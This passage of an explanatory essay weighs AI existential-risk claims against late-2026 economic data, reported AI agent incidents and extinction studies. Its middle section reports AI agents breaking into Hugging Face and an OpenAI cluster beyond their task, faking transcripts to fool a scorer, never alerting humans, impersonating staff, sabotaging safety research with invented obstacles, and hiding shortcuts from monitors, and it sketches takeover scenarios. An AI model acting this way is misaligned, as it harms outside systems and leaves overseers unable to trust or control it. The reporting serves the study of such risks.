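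*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examined the claim that such talk leads politicians to neglect present problems and found it "largely unsupported". Attention to immediate concerns had not fallen, and in some cases had grown alongside discussion of extinction. But the paper came out well before September 2026, so it doesn't cover the month Sinha complained about.

Warnings about extinction may not hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Their test of messages on 1,063 people supported this view. People who want action on extinction may therefore do better by talking about everyday harms.

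Concerns about present and future harms can also lead people to examine the same event. Attorneys general are investigating the Hugging Face attack as a break-in that has already happened, while safety researchers are studying it for signs of what more capable agents might do.

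## Whether jobs, spending and credit are moving toward collapse

The economic scenario is easier to test than the others because Citrini's memo gives dates. It describes an economy in recession by the second quarter of 2027, so good figures for late 2026 can't refute it on their own. But it also describes how jobs, shares and bonds should look by late 2026, and most of those figures are now available.

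### How the memo's dates have held up

| Checkpoint in the memo | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI layoffs begin in early 2026 | Employers blamed AI for 142,393 announced job cuts from January to November, while announced cuts of all kinds fell 41% |
| S&P 500 near 8,000 by October | Record close of 7,822.72 on October 6 |
| Nasdaq above 30,000 by October | Nasdaq 100 at about 31,300; the broader Nasdaq Composite ended November at 24,479 |
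| Fewer than 5.5 million job openings in October | 7.7 million |
| About 1.7 unemployed people per opening | About 0.9 |
| Real wages falling for most of 2026 | Hourly pay up 3% in a year, prices up 3.7% |
| 10-year Treasury yield falls from 4.3% to 3.2% over the following four months | 5.02% on December 4 |

The S&P 500 closed on October 6 only 2% short of the 8,000 forecast in the memo, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes at a Fresh Record, Up 0.6% to 7,822* (2026). AI companies accounted for much of the rise, as predicted, and the Dow was still about 5% below its August peak, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026). But anyone who expected AI to be profitable would have made the same forecast, so its accuracy is weak evidence for the rest of the story.

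Job openings are a better test, and here the memo was badly wrong. ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026) puts them 40% above Citrini's figure. Citrini expected openings for office work in particular to collapse, but they rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services (Irwin, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, 2026). These gains exceed the total increase of 214,000, so openings in the rest of the economy fell slightly. Monthly figures for single industries vary a lot, but the overall rate of openings was the highest since May 2024.

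The bond market has also moved in the opposite direction from Citrini's memo, in which bond investors foresee weak spending and yields drop. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports yields above 5% and a roughly 95% chance, judging by futures prices, that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates on December 9. Central banks raise rates when they fear inflation, and a collapse in demand would normally push inflation down. To match the memo, yields would have to fall by almost two percentage points by about February 2027, when its four months end.

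Real wages fell, as the memo predicted, but they fell because pay rose more slowly than prices, which can happen without AI. The national average can't show whether laid-off professionals are lowering pay in other jobs, as they do in the memo.

### Jobs and layoffs in late 2026

US unemployment was 4.0% in November, the lowest since January 2025. Yet employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected them to add about 90,000. Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell because people left the workforce, which shrank by 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year.

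People who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, so the official rate could understate displacement. But 6.9 million people are unemployed, and adding all of the million missing from the labor force would raise the rate only to about 4.6%. Some of that million also retired or left the country. Economist Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), points out that net immigration is close to zero. By most estimates, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is therefore enough to keep unemployment from rising.

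The labor market is good for people who already have jobs but harder for people who need one. Employers lay off or dismiss only 1% of workers a month, near the historic low, but they also hire slowly. Fewer people are quitting, which usually means workers doubt they could find a better job.

Layoffs blamed on AI jumped in November. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) says US employers announced 75,321 job cuts that month, up 71% from October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Employers attributed 20,992 of them to AI, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm says consumer goods makers and insurers are now citing AI, not just technology companies. Procter & Gamble, for instance, plans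 to use automation to cut its product-supply staff by 20–30% by 2030.

The spread of job cuts from technology to other industries matches Citrini's prediction, but the cuts are still few. If half of US jobs are white-collar, as the memo says, there are about 80 million of them. The 142,393 cuts blamed on AI from January to November equal less than 0.2% of that total. The memo's example is a loss of 2% of white-collar jobs, or about 1.6 million.

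The count of job cuts attributed to AI can be too high or too low. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because investors prefer a story about efficiency to one about weak sales. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) questioned employers' explanations because they didn't match the labor data. The count also misses jobs that disappear when a company lets AI do the work of people who retire, since the company never announces a layoff.

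### Young workers in exposed jobs

If companies are quietly replacing people with AI, the effect should show up first among people looking for a first job. The best-known evidence for this is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an August 2025 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford. They used monthly records on millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, fell 13% relative to that of young people in less exposed work. Among young software developers, employment was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline.

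The 13% is a relative figure and doesn't mean that 13% of these young people were laid off. The economists compared workers within the same firm to allow for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as a bad year for sales. This answers much of the objection that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped, but not all of it, since a firm correcting such a mistake might cut back on junior programmers first.

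In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard studied résumés and job postings from about 285,000 US firms. They classed firms as AI adopters if they had advertised for people to integrate AI into the business. Within six quarters, junior employment at adopters had fallen by about 8% relative to other firms, mostly because adopters hired fewer juniors. Firms that adopt AI early may differ from the rest in other ways, so this evidence is also suggestive rather than conclusive.

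Other researchers have found little or no effect. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1% on either. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of occupations across the US workforce had changed only slightly faster since the release of ChatGPT than it did when the internet arrived. Both studies mainly cover a time before AI agents could do long tasks alone, so they are weak evidence about 2026.

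A more recent study helps to explain why the results differ. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in occupations exposed to AI. They also found that young people were starting jobs in those occupations about 14% less often than in 2022, though this result was barely statistically significant. Someone who isn't hired for such a job may stay in college or work in a café instead, and won't appear in the figures for layoffs or unemployed programmers.

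Together, these studies make it fairly likely that AI has reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations. That is a serious problem for the people affected, but it is unlikely to start a displacement spiral, because people in their early twenties don't spend much. According to the memo, the top 10% of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending. Citrini's scenario depends on well-paid, experienced people losing their jobs, and the studies find the least effect on that group.

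### Call centers and computer code

Customer service is a good place to look for faster displacement because chatbots have done parts of the job for years. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that call center employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who move on find other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

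Contact centers and other outsourcing firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry's association, cited in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026). Both findings can be true, because the Philippines can gain work from more expensive countries while the world total shrinks, and the association's figure includes business services other than call centers. The association also has an interest in reporting growth. Even the worse figure is a fall of about 2% a year, in one of the occupations where AI has had the longest time to replace people. At that rate, many employers could shrink just by not replacing everyone who leaves. The drop in pay fits the memo better, because it means displaced workers can find jobs and still have less to spend.

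Programming shows why AI can be slow to replace workers even when it does much of the work. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

A company with 100 programmers would need only 36 of them to maintain the same amount of coding activity, but 77 to maintain the same number of releases. The second number is closer to what matters for jobs, because customers pay for finished software. Releasing software also takes work that faster coding doesn't speed up much, such as deciding what to build, checking it and getting it approved.

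The extra code isn't necessarily bad. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026), he and colleagues followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer doubled, and the share the firm later had to undo did not rise. As the title suggests, human review can become the bottleneck.

This gap slows displacement only while people are needed for the remaining steps. If agents become good enough to review and test software too, output could quickly catch up with coding, and several years of delayed job losses might happen at once. The download figures are also less reassuring for workers than they seem. Companies could keep all their programmers and sell more if customers wanted much more software, but otherwise the easiest way to profit from a 30% gain is to employ fewer people.

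### Spending and credit

Consumers show little sign yet of cutting back. Americans spent a record $13.1 billion online on Black Friday, 11.1% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). The increase is well above inflation, but the figure covers a single day and leaves out shops, where people may have spent less. It is also early to look for a drop in spending, since the high earners in the memo live on savings at first.

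Credit looks more worrying, but mostly for a different reason than the one Citrini gave. In late November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the global financial system. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

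This warning is about an investment bust, not Citrini's crash, in which AI suppliers do very well. Disappointing sales could make a bust more likely, because AI companies may struggle to repay their debts. But weak sales also suggest that employers aren't replacing people as fast as investors hoped, which could make Citrini's crash less likely.

If the market's recent falls are the beginning of anything, they look like the beginning of a bust. The Korea Times' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported that investors were worried about the cost of AI, the borrowing behind it and the returns. On December 4 the S&P 500 fell 1.5% after reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was stuck at about $50 billion, nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) attributed the fall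 to doubts about whether AI is profitable and to problems specific to Nvidia, whose shares lost 7.8%. Health care and most other non-technology shares held up better, the reverse of the pattern in Citrini's crash. The S&P 500 was also only 7% below its October 6 record, compared with 38% in Citrini's memo.

Many people could still lose their jobs in a bust. Manufacturers, helped by AI investment, added 13,000 jobs in November. Private employers as a whole added just 6,000, so private employment outside manufacturing fell.

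Rising interest rates also threaten the memo's weakest borrowers. Private credit loans usually have floating rates, so a software company with one pays more interest soon after the Federal Reserve raises rates. It could then default even if AI had taken only a few of its customers. Such defaults would produce some of the memo's headlines about bad software loans without a displacement spiral.

### What economists expect if AI improves fast

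Forecasts differ widely because economists disagree about how much work will still need people. In August 2025, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that widespread adoption of AI would displace 6–7% of US workers. They expected unemployment to rise by only about half a percentage point during the transition, because most of those workers would find other jobs. That forecast depends heavily on the pace of displacement. Spread over ten years, the losses would affect less than 1% of workers a year, far fewer than employers already lay off, but the same losses in a single year would resemble a severe recession.

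In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked economists what would happen if AI progressed rapidly. Their median forecast for annual US growth was still below 5%. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 61.8% now to about 55% by 2050, with AI causing roughly half of the drop. That would affect millions of people, but over a generation rather than the two years in the memo.

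Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a more extreme case in which machines do every economically valuable task better than people. Growth would then depend on how fast the economy can add computers and robots, not on the number of workers. They argue that output could grow almost as fast as computing power has historically grown, at 20–30% a year. At 25%, an economy doubles in just over three years. People would find work only where they were cheaper than machines, and Growiec and Prettner expect machines to become cheaper eventually.

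This is a theoretical result, not a forecast for the next few years, and it assumes that energy doesn't run short. They also note that firms may have to reorganize before they benefit from AI, and that productivity can stagnate or fall in the meantime. If they are right about full automation, the long-run danger is an economy that booms without needing most people, which is closer to gradual disempowerment than to a depression.

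### What a spiral would look like in the figures

The earliest sign would be experienced, well-paid office workers making up a growing share of those laid off. Total layoffs would rise well above 1% a month, and openings in finance and professional services would fall instead of rising. In the memo, weekly new claims for unemployment benefits reach 487,000 in the third quarter of 2027, mostly from white-collar workers.

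Spending should weaken next, first in places where many people work in technology or finance. In Citrini's example, growth in Mastercard's purchase volume slows from 5.9% to 3.4% in early 2027. A slowdown like that would be stronger evidence of a move toward collapse if prices were stable and petrol was cheap, because inflation can also force people to cut back.

Household finances would weaken later, as people borrowed against their homes, withdrew retirement savings and ran up credit card bills while still paying the mortgage. Missed payments by borrowers with excellent credit records would be a much stronger sign of collapse than defaults by software companies, because high interest rates alone could cause those defaults.

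All of this could also happen in an ordinary recession. A spiral would differ in that companies with falling sales would buy more AI and use it to replace more staff, whereas in most downturns they cut spending on technology along with everything else.

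## Whether AI systems act against the people who run them

Unlike economic collapse or an AI-assisted attack, a takeover requires a system that works against the people who run it. Until 2026, most of the evidence on whether systems do this came from laboratory tests that researchers had designed to provoke it. In July of that year, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems although nobody had told them to.

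The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which Bengio chaired, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. The report concluded that AI systems at the time weren't capable of this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also said that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was, and that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use. The report predates the incidents of July to November and the models involved in them.

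### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Starting July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sealed environment. It had reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models could do.

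Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both safety organizations. They found that an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could read it. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

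If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them used the message board. But more than 90% of the agents active there when the attack began to grow rapidly were quick to join it. Some acted as managers and handed out hundreds of assignments.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers a longer period. Agents had left notes for one another during training as early as May 12, and an internal team noticed some of them later that month. However, the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know about the message board. After the attack on Hugging Face, agents turned back to OpenAI's network, and by July 19 they had full administrator access to one of its research clusters. An alert that day led staff to investigate and start shutting down the test. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". People regained control, so it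 falls short of the Safety Report's definition, but they took nearly two weeks to notice what was happening.

### What the agents were after

The evidence on motive comes mainly from the agents' written reasoning, the notes a model produces as it works through a problem. It indicates that they attacked Hugging Face to find clues about how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had found a way to work out the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also check their transcripts and fail anyone who hadn't used the intended flaw. That flaw can't produce the flag for an estimated 30–40% of the programs, so the agents looked for a way to fool the scorer.

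Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled about 60 as mainly trying to learn about the scorer and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. Many had additional motives, and 66 showed a broader interest in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully.

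The transcript check that the agents predicted did not exist. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

Impossible tasks seem to have been a major cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

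The agents' cooperation is harder to explain as the pursuit of a score. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances so that others could learn from the result. Others persuaded one agent to end its run early, although it had a very large budget left. It reasoned that it had little to lose because it thought the scorer would penalize the way it had already seen the flag. OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams. It also found that agents took instructions from one another too readily. One hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead when another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

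Many agents acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. In every case the investigators saw, the agents were trying to trick the automated scorer. They rarely wrote about hiding from people, although people would have read the same transcripts. A system planning a takeover would make hiding from people its priority, because people can shut it down and a scorer can't.

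### How far to trust these accounts

Wijk and colleagues' figures are more reliable than their account of the agents' motives. They traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and estimate that the transcripts they had cover more than 90% of the board's activity from July 7 to 13. But there was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

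The investigators also couldn't run the main model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. On the forum LessWrong, commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* objected that the investigation was too narrow, and one said nobody should call it independent. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The narrow scope is the bigger problem, because they had agreed not to study how training produced the behavior or whether the agents would have done something worse under other circumstances.

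OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could drop more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it improved that monitoring with knowledge of the attack, so this doesn't show that it would catch a different one. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

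### Gemini 4 Argon

Google's October findings were less alarming. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, reported that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes one such test for earlier Gemini models, in which the model reviews a series of code changes, including an upgrade to the software that monitors for scheming. A misaligned model would have reason to find an excuse to undo the upgrade.

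A month later, Argon agents attacked a real website. IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026) reports that the safety company Trajectory Labs told about 40 agents never to stop or give up, then asked them for official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist. The agents began probing the site of Epoch AI, which runs the related benchmark, for passwords and evaluation records. Epoch AI noticed and set up a hotline for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours the agents sent 487 messages, some impersonating real employees. The testers then switched to a copy of the site, but some agents recognized the switch and went back to the real one.

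The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Argon behaved well when Google gave it a chance to weaken human oversight, but badly when Trajectory Labs gave it a task it couldn't complete honestly. One would expect this from a system too strongly driven to finish its task. The order never to give up explains some of its persistence, but it impersonated someone without being told to.

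### Models that consider their own training

In October, the safety lab Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, occasionally reasoned about how its actions might shape future models, although nothing in the tests mentioned training (Højmark and Newman, 2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). For example, it sometimes reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the misbehavior and make it more common later.

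GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting aims that it thought its developers wanted, but the researchers warn that the same reasoning could protect bad aims. A misaligned model would need this kind of reasoning to get through training with its aims intact and later turn against the people who run it.

OpenAI saw similar reasoning in an internal model, which in some cases wrote requests for its output to be left out of training or given a negative reward. A system that aimed only to maximize its reward would be unlikely to do this. Although the requests seem conscientious, a model that tries to influence its own training, even with good intentions, is taking on a decision that belongs to its developers.

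Højmark and Newman's best guess is that GLM-5.3's reasoning grew out of reward-seeking, as the model learned in training to work out what would earn a high score. If they are right, ordinary reward-seeking can teach a model a skill it would need to hide bad aims. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular also caught the model cheating and breaking instructions in separate tests.

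Another finding is hard to explain as score-chasing, because it involves a model completing fewer tasks. SnipVote's *GPT-6 Astra sabotages AI safety efforts* (2026), a page of AI-written summaries of an OpenAI report, states that the model completed 40% fewer tasks when they were presented as safety research than when they were presented as work on AI capabilities. It invented obstacles and abandoned working solutions, and OpenAI's monitors did not notice. This is covert action against the developers, but it isn't necessarily a bid for power. The page links the gap to ethical doubts, and safety researchers often ask for things that look harmful, such as a deliberately deceptive model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests might have taught it to stall on these.

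### Power-seeking or an over-eager pursuit of a score

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gives the more alarming reading of the July attack as a personal opinion. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a takeover. The earlier cases typically involved a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file, while in July more than a thousand agents worked together for days.

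Cotra expects that by early 2027 AI agents will probably be able to sustain a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models as the company built them. If the company handed more and more of its work to the agents, they might end up controlling it, and by then governments and armies might depend on its systems.

A commenter on the essay suggests a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to finish their tasks and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped them do so. Most of the July evidence fits this explanation better. For example, one of the main coordinators stopped focusing on Hugging Face after finding no link between its systems and the programs in the test. The explanation accounts less well for the sacrifices and the general pursuit of credentials.

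The simpler reading, that the agent will do anything for a score, is only partly reassuring. Such an agent can cause more damage as it becomes more capable. A very capable one would have a reason to seize control of the grading and stop people from taking it back, following the old argument that power is useful for almost any aim. The two readings therefore imply similar behavior in very capable systems, but different behavior before that point.

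| | Pursuit of a score | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| When agents break rules | Mostly when a graded task is hard or impossible | Whenever they can gain access without being stopped |
| What they do with access | Use it for the task | Keep and extend it after the task ends |
| Whom they deceive | The scorer, and people who stand between them and the answer | Mainly people who could shut them down |
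| If developers fix the grading | Cheating falls | Visible cheating falls, but hidden activity continues |
| As capability grows | Cheating becomes more ambitious unless training improves | Agents may look better behaved until they are hard to stop |

### What would settle it

On December 6, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is what should happen if bad grading causes cheating and companies have improved the grading. But a power-seeking model would also stop cheating where people were likely to catch it, so the result fits either explanation.

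A more informative experiment would give agents an impossible task and an approved way to stop. OpenAI is now training its models to recognize broken tasks and either stop or ask for help. The score-chasing explanation becomes much stronger if agents trained this way no longer collect credentials they don't need, and it fails if they keep collecting them when they can no longer raise their score.

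Researchers would also have to know how agents behave when they think nobody is watching, which is difficult because models often suspect they are being tested. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that removing phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" from the instructions reduced sabotage, so the wording may have prompted some of it. Suspecting a test can also make a model behave better or worse than it otherwise would. One model concluded that it was being tested on its ability to deceive and ought to pass. Records of ordinary use would be better evidence than invented scenarios.

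A model's written reasoning can also mislead. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's examination of a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a good measure of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. The July agents wrote openly about cheating, which suggests that their reasoning was fairly candid, but a later model might cheat without writing anything suspicious.

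What a model does after breaking a rule may be more informative than its reasoning. When Anthropic studied sabotage in a fictional project at an AI company, several models interfered without permission but disclosed it. People can correct a model that reports its interference, whereas takeover stories depend on covert sabotage.

Training records could show why AI agents seek unauthorized access. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. If agents learn to seek unauthorized access only where it raises their score, better grading should reduce it. OpenAI's records lend some support to this, since attempts to probe systems beyond the task became more common during a training run that rewarded them. But the records cover one model and come from the company that trained it.

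The clearest sign of power-seeking would be if an agent secretly kept its access after finishing its task and used it for something no grader would reward. OpenAI's account of July doesn't describe any agent doing this. The outside investigators couldn't rule it out for the whole incident because their inquiry stopped at July 13, six days before the agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own cluster.

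## Whether any of these events could kill everyone or be permanent

An AI system that turned against its owners, or a terrorist with an engineered virus, would still be far from killing everyone. More than eight billion people live across six continents and thousands of islands, and some depend on modern infrastructure much more than others. A blackout that made a city unlivable might barely affect a village that grows its own food. People also change their behavior when they are in danger. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa quarantined arriving ships, and the influenza pandemic killed nobody there, while it killed about a fifth of the population in neighboring Western Samoa.

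Anyone who argues that one of these events would cause extinction has to explain how it would kill the last few thousand people as well as the first few billion. Claims of irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment also need a reason why survivors could never rebuild or why nobody could ever take power back.

### The barriers between a disaster and a permanent loss

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki suggest checking such arguments one step at a time, which they call the pathway-and-barrier approach. A pathway starts when an AI system, or someone using one, causes real harm. The harm then spreads widely, efforts to stop it fail, and civilization suffers a catastrophe. Finally, people fail to preserve or restore what they need for a worthwhile future. At each step, a barrier such as a quarantine, a backup power supply or a rival government might stop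 the process. Each step also needs its own evidence, because proof that a failure can spread doesn't show whether survivors could recover from it.

If one essential barrier holds, it blocks that path to catastrophe, though another may stay open. Barriers that look separate can fail together. A hospital may have a backup generator and a backup radio, but if both depend on fuel from the same supplier, both will stop when that fuel runs out. A society can also keep its engineers and equipment but lose the ability to coordinate them. For example, when a power failure cuts communications, repair crews take longer to restore the power.

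The Sienickis also break down the total chance of an existential outcome, which in simplified notation is *pe* + *g*. Here *p* is the chance of a catastrophe, *e* is the chance that such a catastrophe proves existential, and *g* is the chance of an existential outcome without any catastrophe, as in gradual disempowerment. They don't estimate these quantities, but to take invented numbers, if *p* is 10%, *e* is 5% and *g* is 2%, the total is 2.5%, and four fifths of it comes from outcomes without a catastrophe.

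The formula also shows that the risk from catastrophes can fall even when recovery from them becomes less likely, so it is a mistake to judge the danger by *e* alone. Suppose better vaccines prevent most of the pandemics that humanity would have survived anyway. The chance of a catastrophe falls from 10% to 2%, but *e* rises from 5% to 20% because the remaining catastrophes are the worst ones. The risk from catastrophes still falls, from 0.5% to 0.4%, even though *e* has quadrupled.

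### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the final steps on this path. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led it, describes the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They defined extinction as the death of every human being, not the collapse of society. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They looked at nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the planet.

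**Nuclear war.** The nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads between them. The RAND team expects some people would survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched them all. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The report found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

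RAND also considered whether AI could start such a war, for example by deceiving the people in charge. It judged in 2025 that safeguards prevent this "at present", ABC News reported. Any nuclear power could make that judgment obsolete by changing how it decides to launch. The finding about extinction should last longer, because it depends on the number of warheads and on where people live.

**Disease.** RAND considers extinction by disease plausible but very difficult to bring about. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. But communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, so an AI would have to track down the survivors. RAND couldn't determine whether this scenario was a likely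 extinction risk and couldn't rule it out.

**Heating the planet.** RAND thinks ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move, to the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries, and enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. RAND calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but says it is unclear what AI would contribute.

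The heating scenario passed RAND's physical test most clearly, although AI has no obvious part in it. The scenario also requires secrecy, because governments would have time to shut down the factories if they found them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned ozone-destroying gas had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted. Air measurements can therefore expose hidden production, but in that case it took years.

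RAND concluded that an AI could cause extinction by any of these routes only if it aimed to do so, controlled the physical systems that create the threat, persuaded or deceived people so that they helped it and didn't notice what it was doing, and could keep working without humans to maintain it. Vermeer thinks someone could build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps by accident.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can break into computer systems and hide some of what they do. AI is much further from being able to keep running without people to maintain it. In RAND's pandemic scenario, the infrastructure that AI runs on "would almost certainly shut down", according to the report as quoted by The Sociable. Robots could eventually do the maintenance, and RAND researchers warn in a separate paper that millions of robots may be only "a software update away" from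 serving a hostile AI. But taking over a robot is easier than making it useful, since new software doesn't enable a warehouse robot to repair a power station.

The most debatable of the four requirements is the objective of causing extinction. RAND found that extinction wasn't plausible in any of its scenarios unless someone deliberately sought it. But in several takeover stories, humanity dies as a side effect. Bostrom's AI turns the planet into paper clip factories, and Critch and Tsimerman's robots replace farms with solar panels. RAND didn't study routes like these, so its finding doesn't rule them out.

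The report also allows for combinations of events. A disease that left many survivors might still lead to extinction if another attack then struck the places where they lived. Even without a second attack, a small population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. If survivors had a 5% chance of dying out in each century, they would have about a 40% chance of dying out within a thousand years, unless their numbers grew and made them safer. So the presence of survivors a year after a catastrophe wouldn't show that humanity had escaped extinction.

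### A depression, a pandemic and a dictatorship

The same barriers stop different disasters at different points. In the table, each disaster is bad enough to get past the early barriers.

| | Depression | Engineered pandemic | Robot-backed dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting event | AI layoffs cut spending | Someone releases a pathogen | A ruler replaces soldiers and officials with machines |
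| How it spreads | Trade and debt | Infection | Conquest, or deals with other dictators |
| What could stop it | Payments to households, support for banks | Quarantine, vaccines | Courts, mutiny, rival states |
| What recovery needs | Demand for goods and workers | Enough survivors who can find food and one another | A way to remove the regime |
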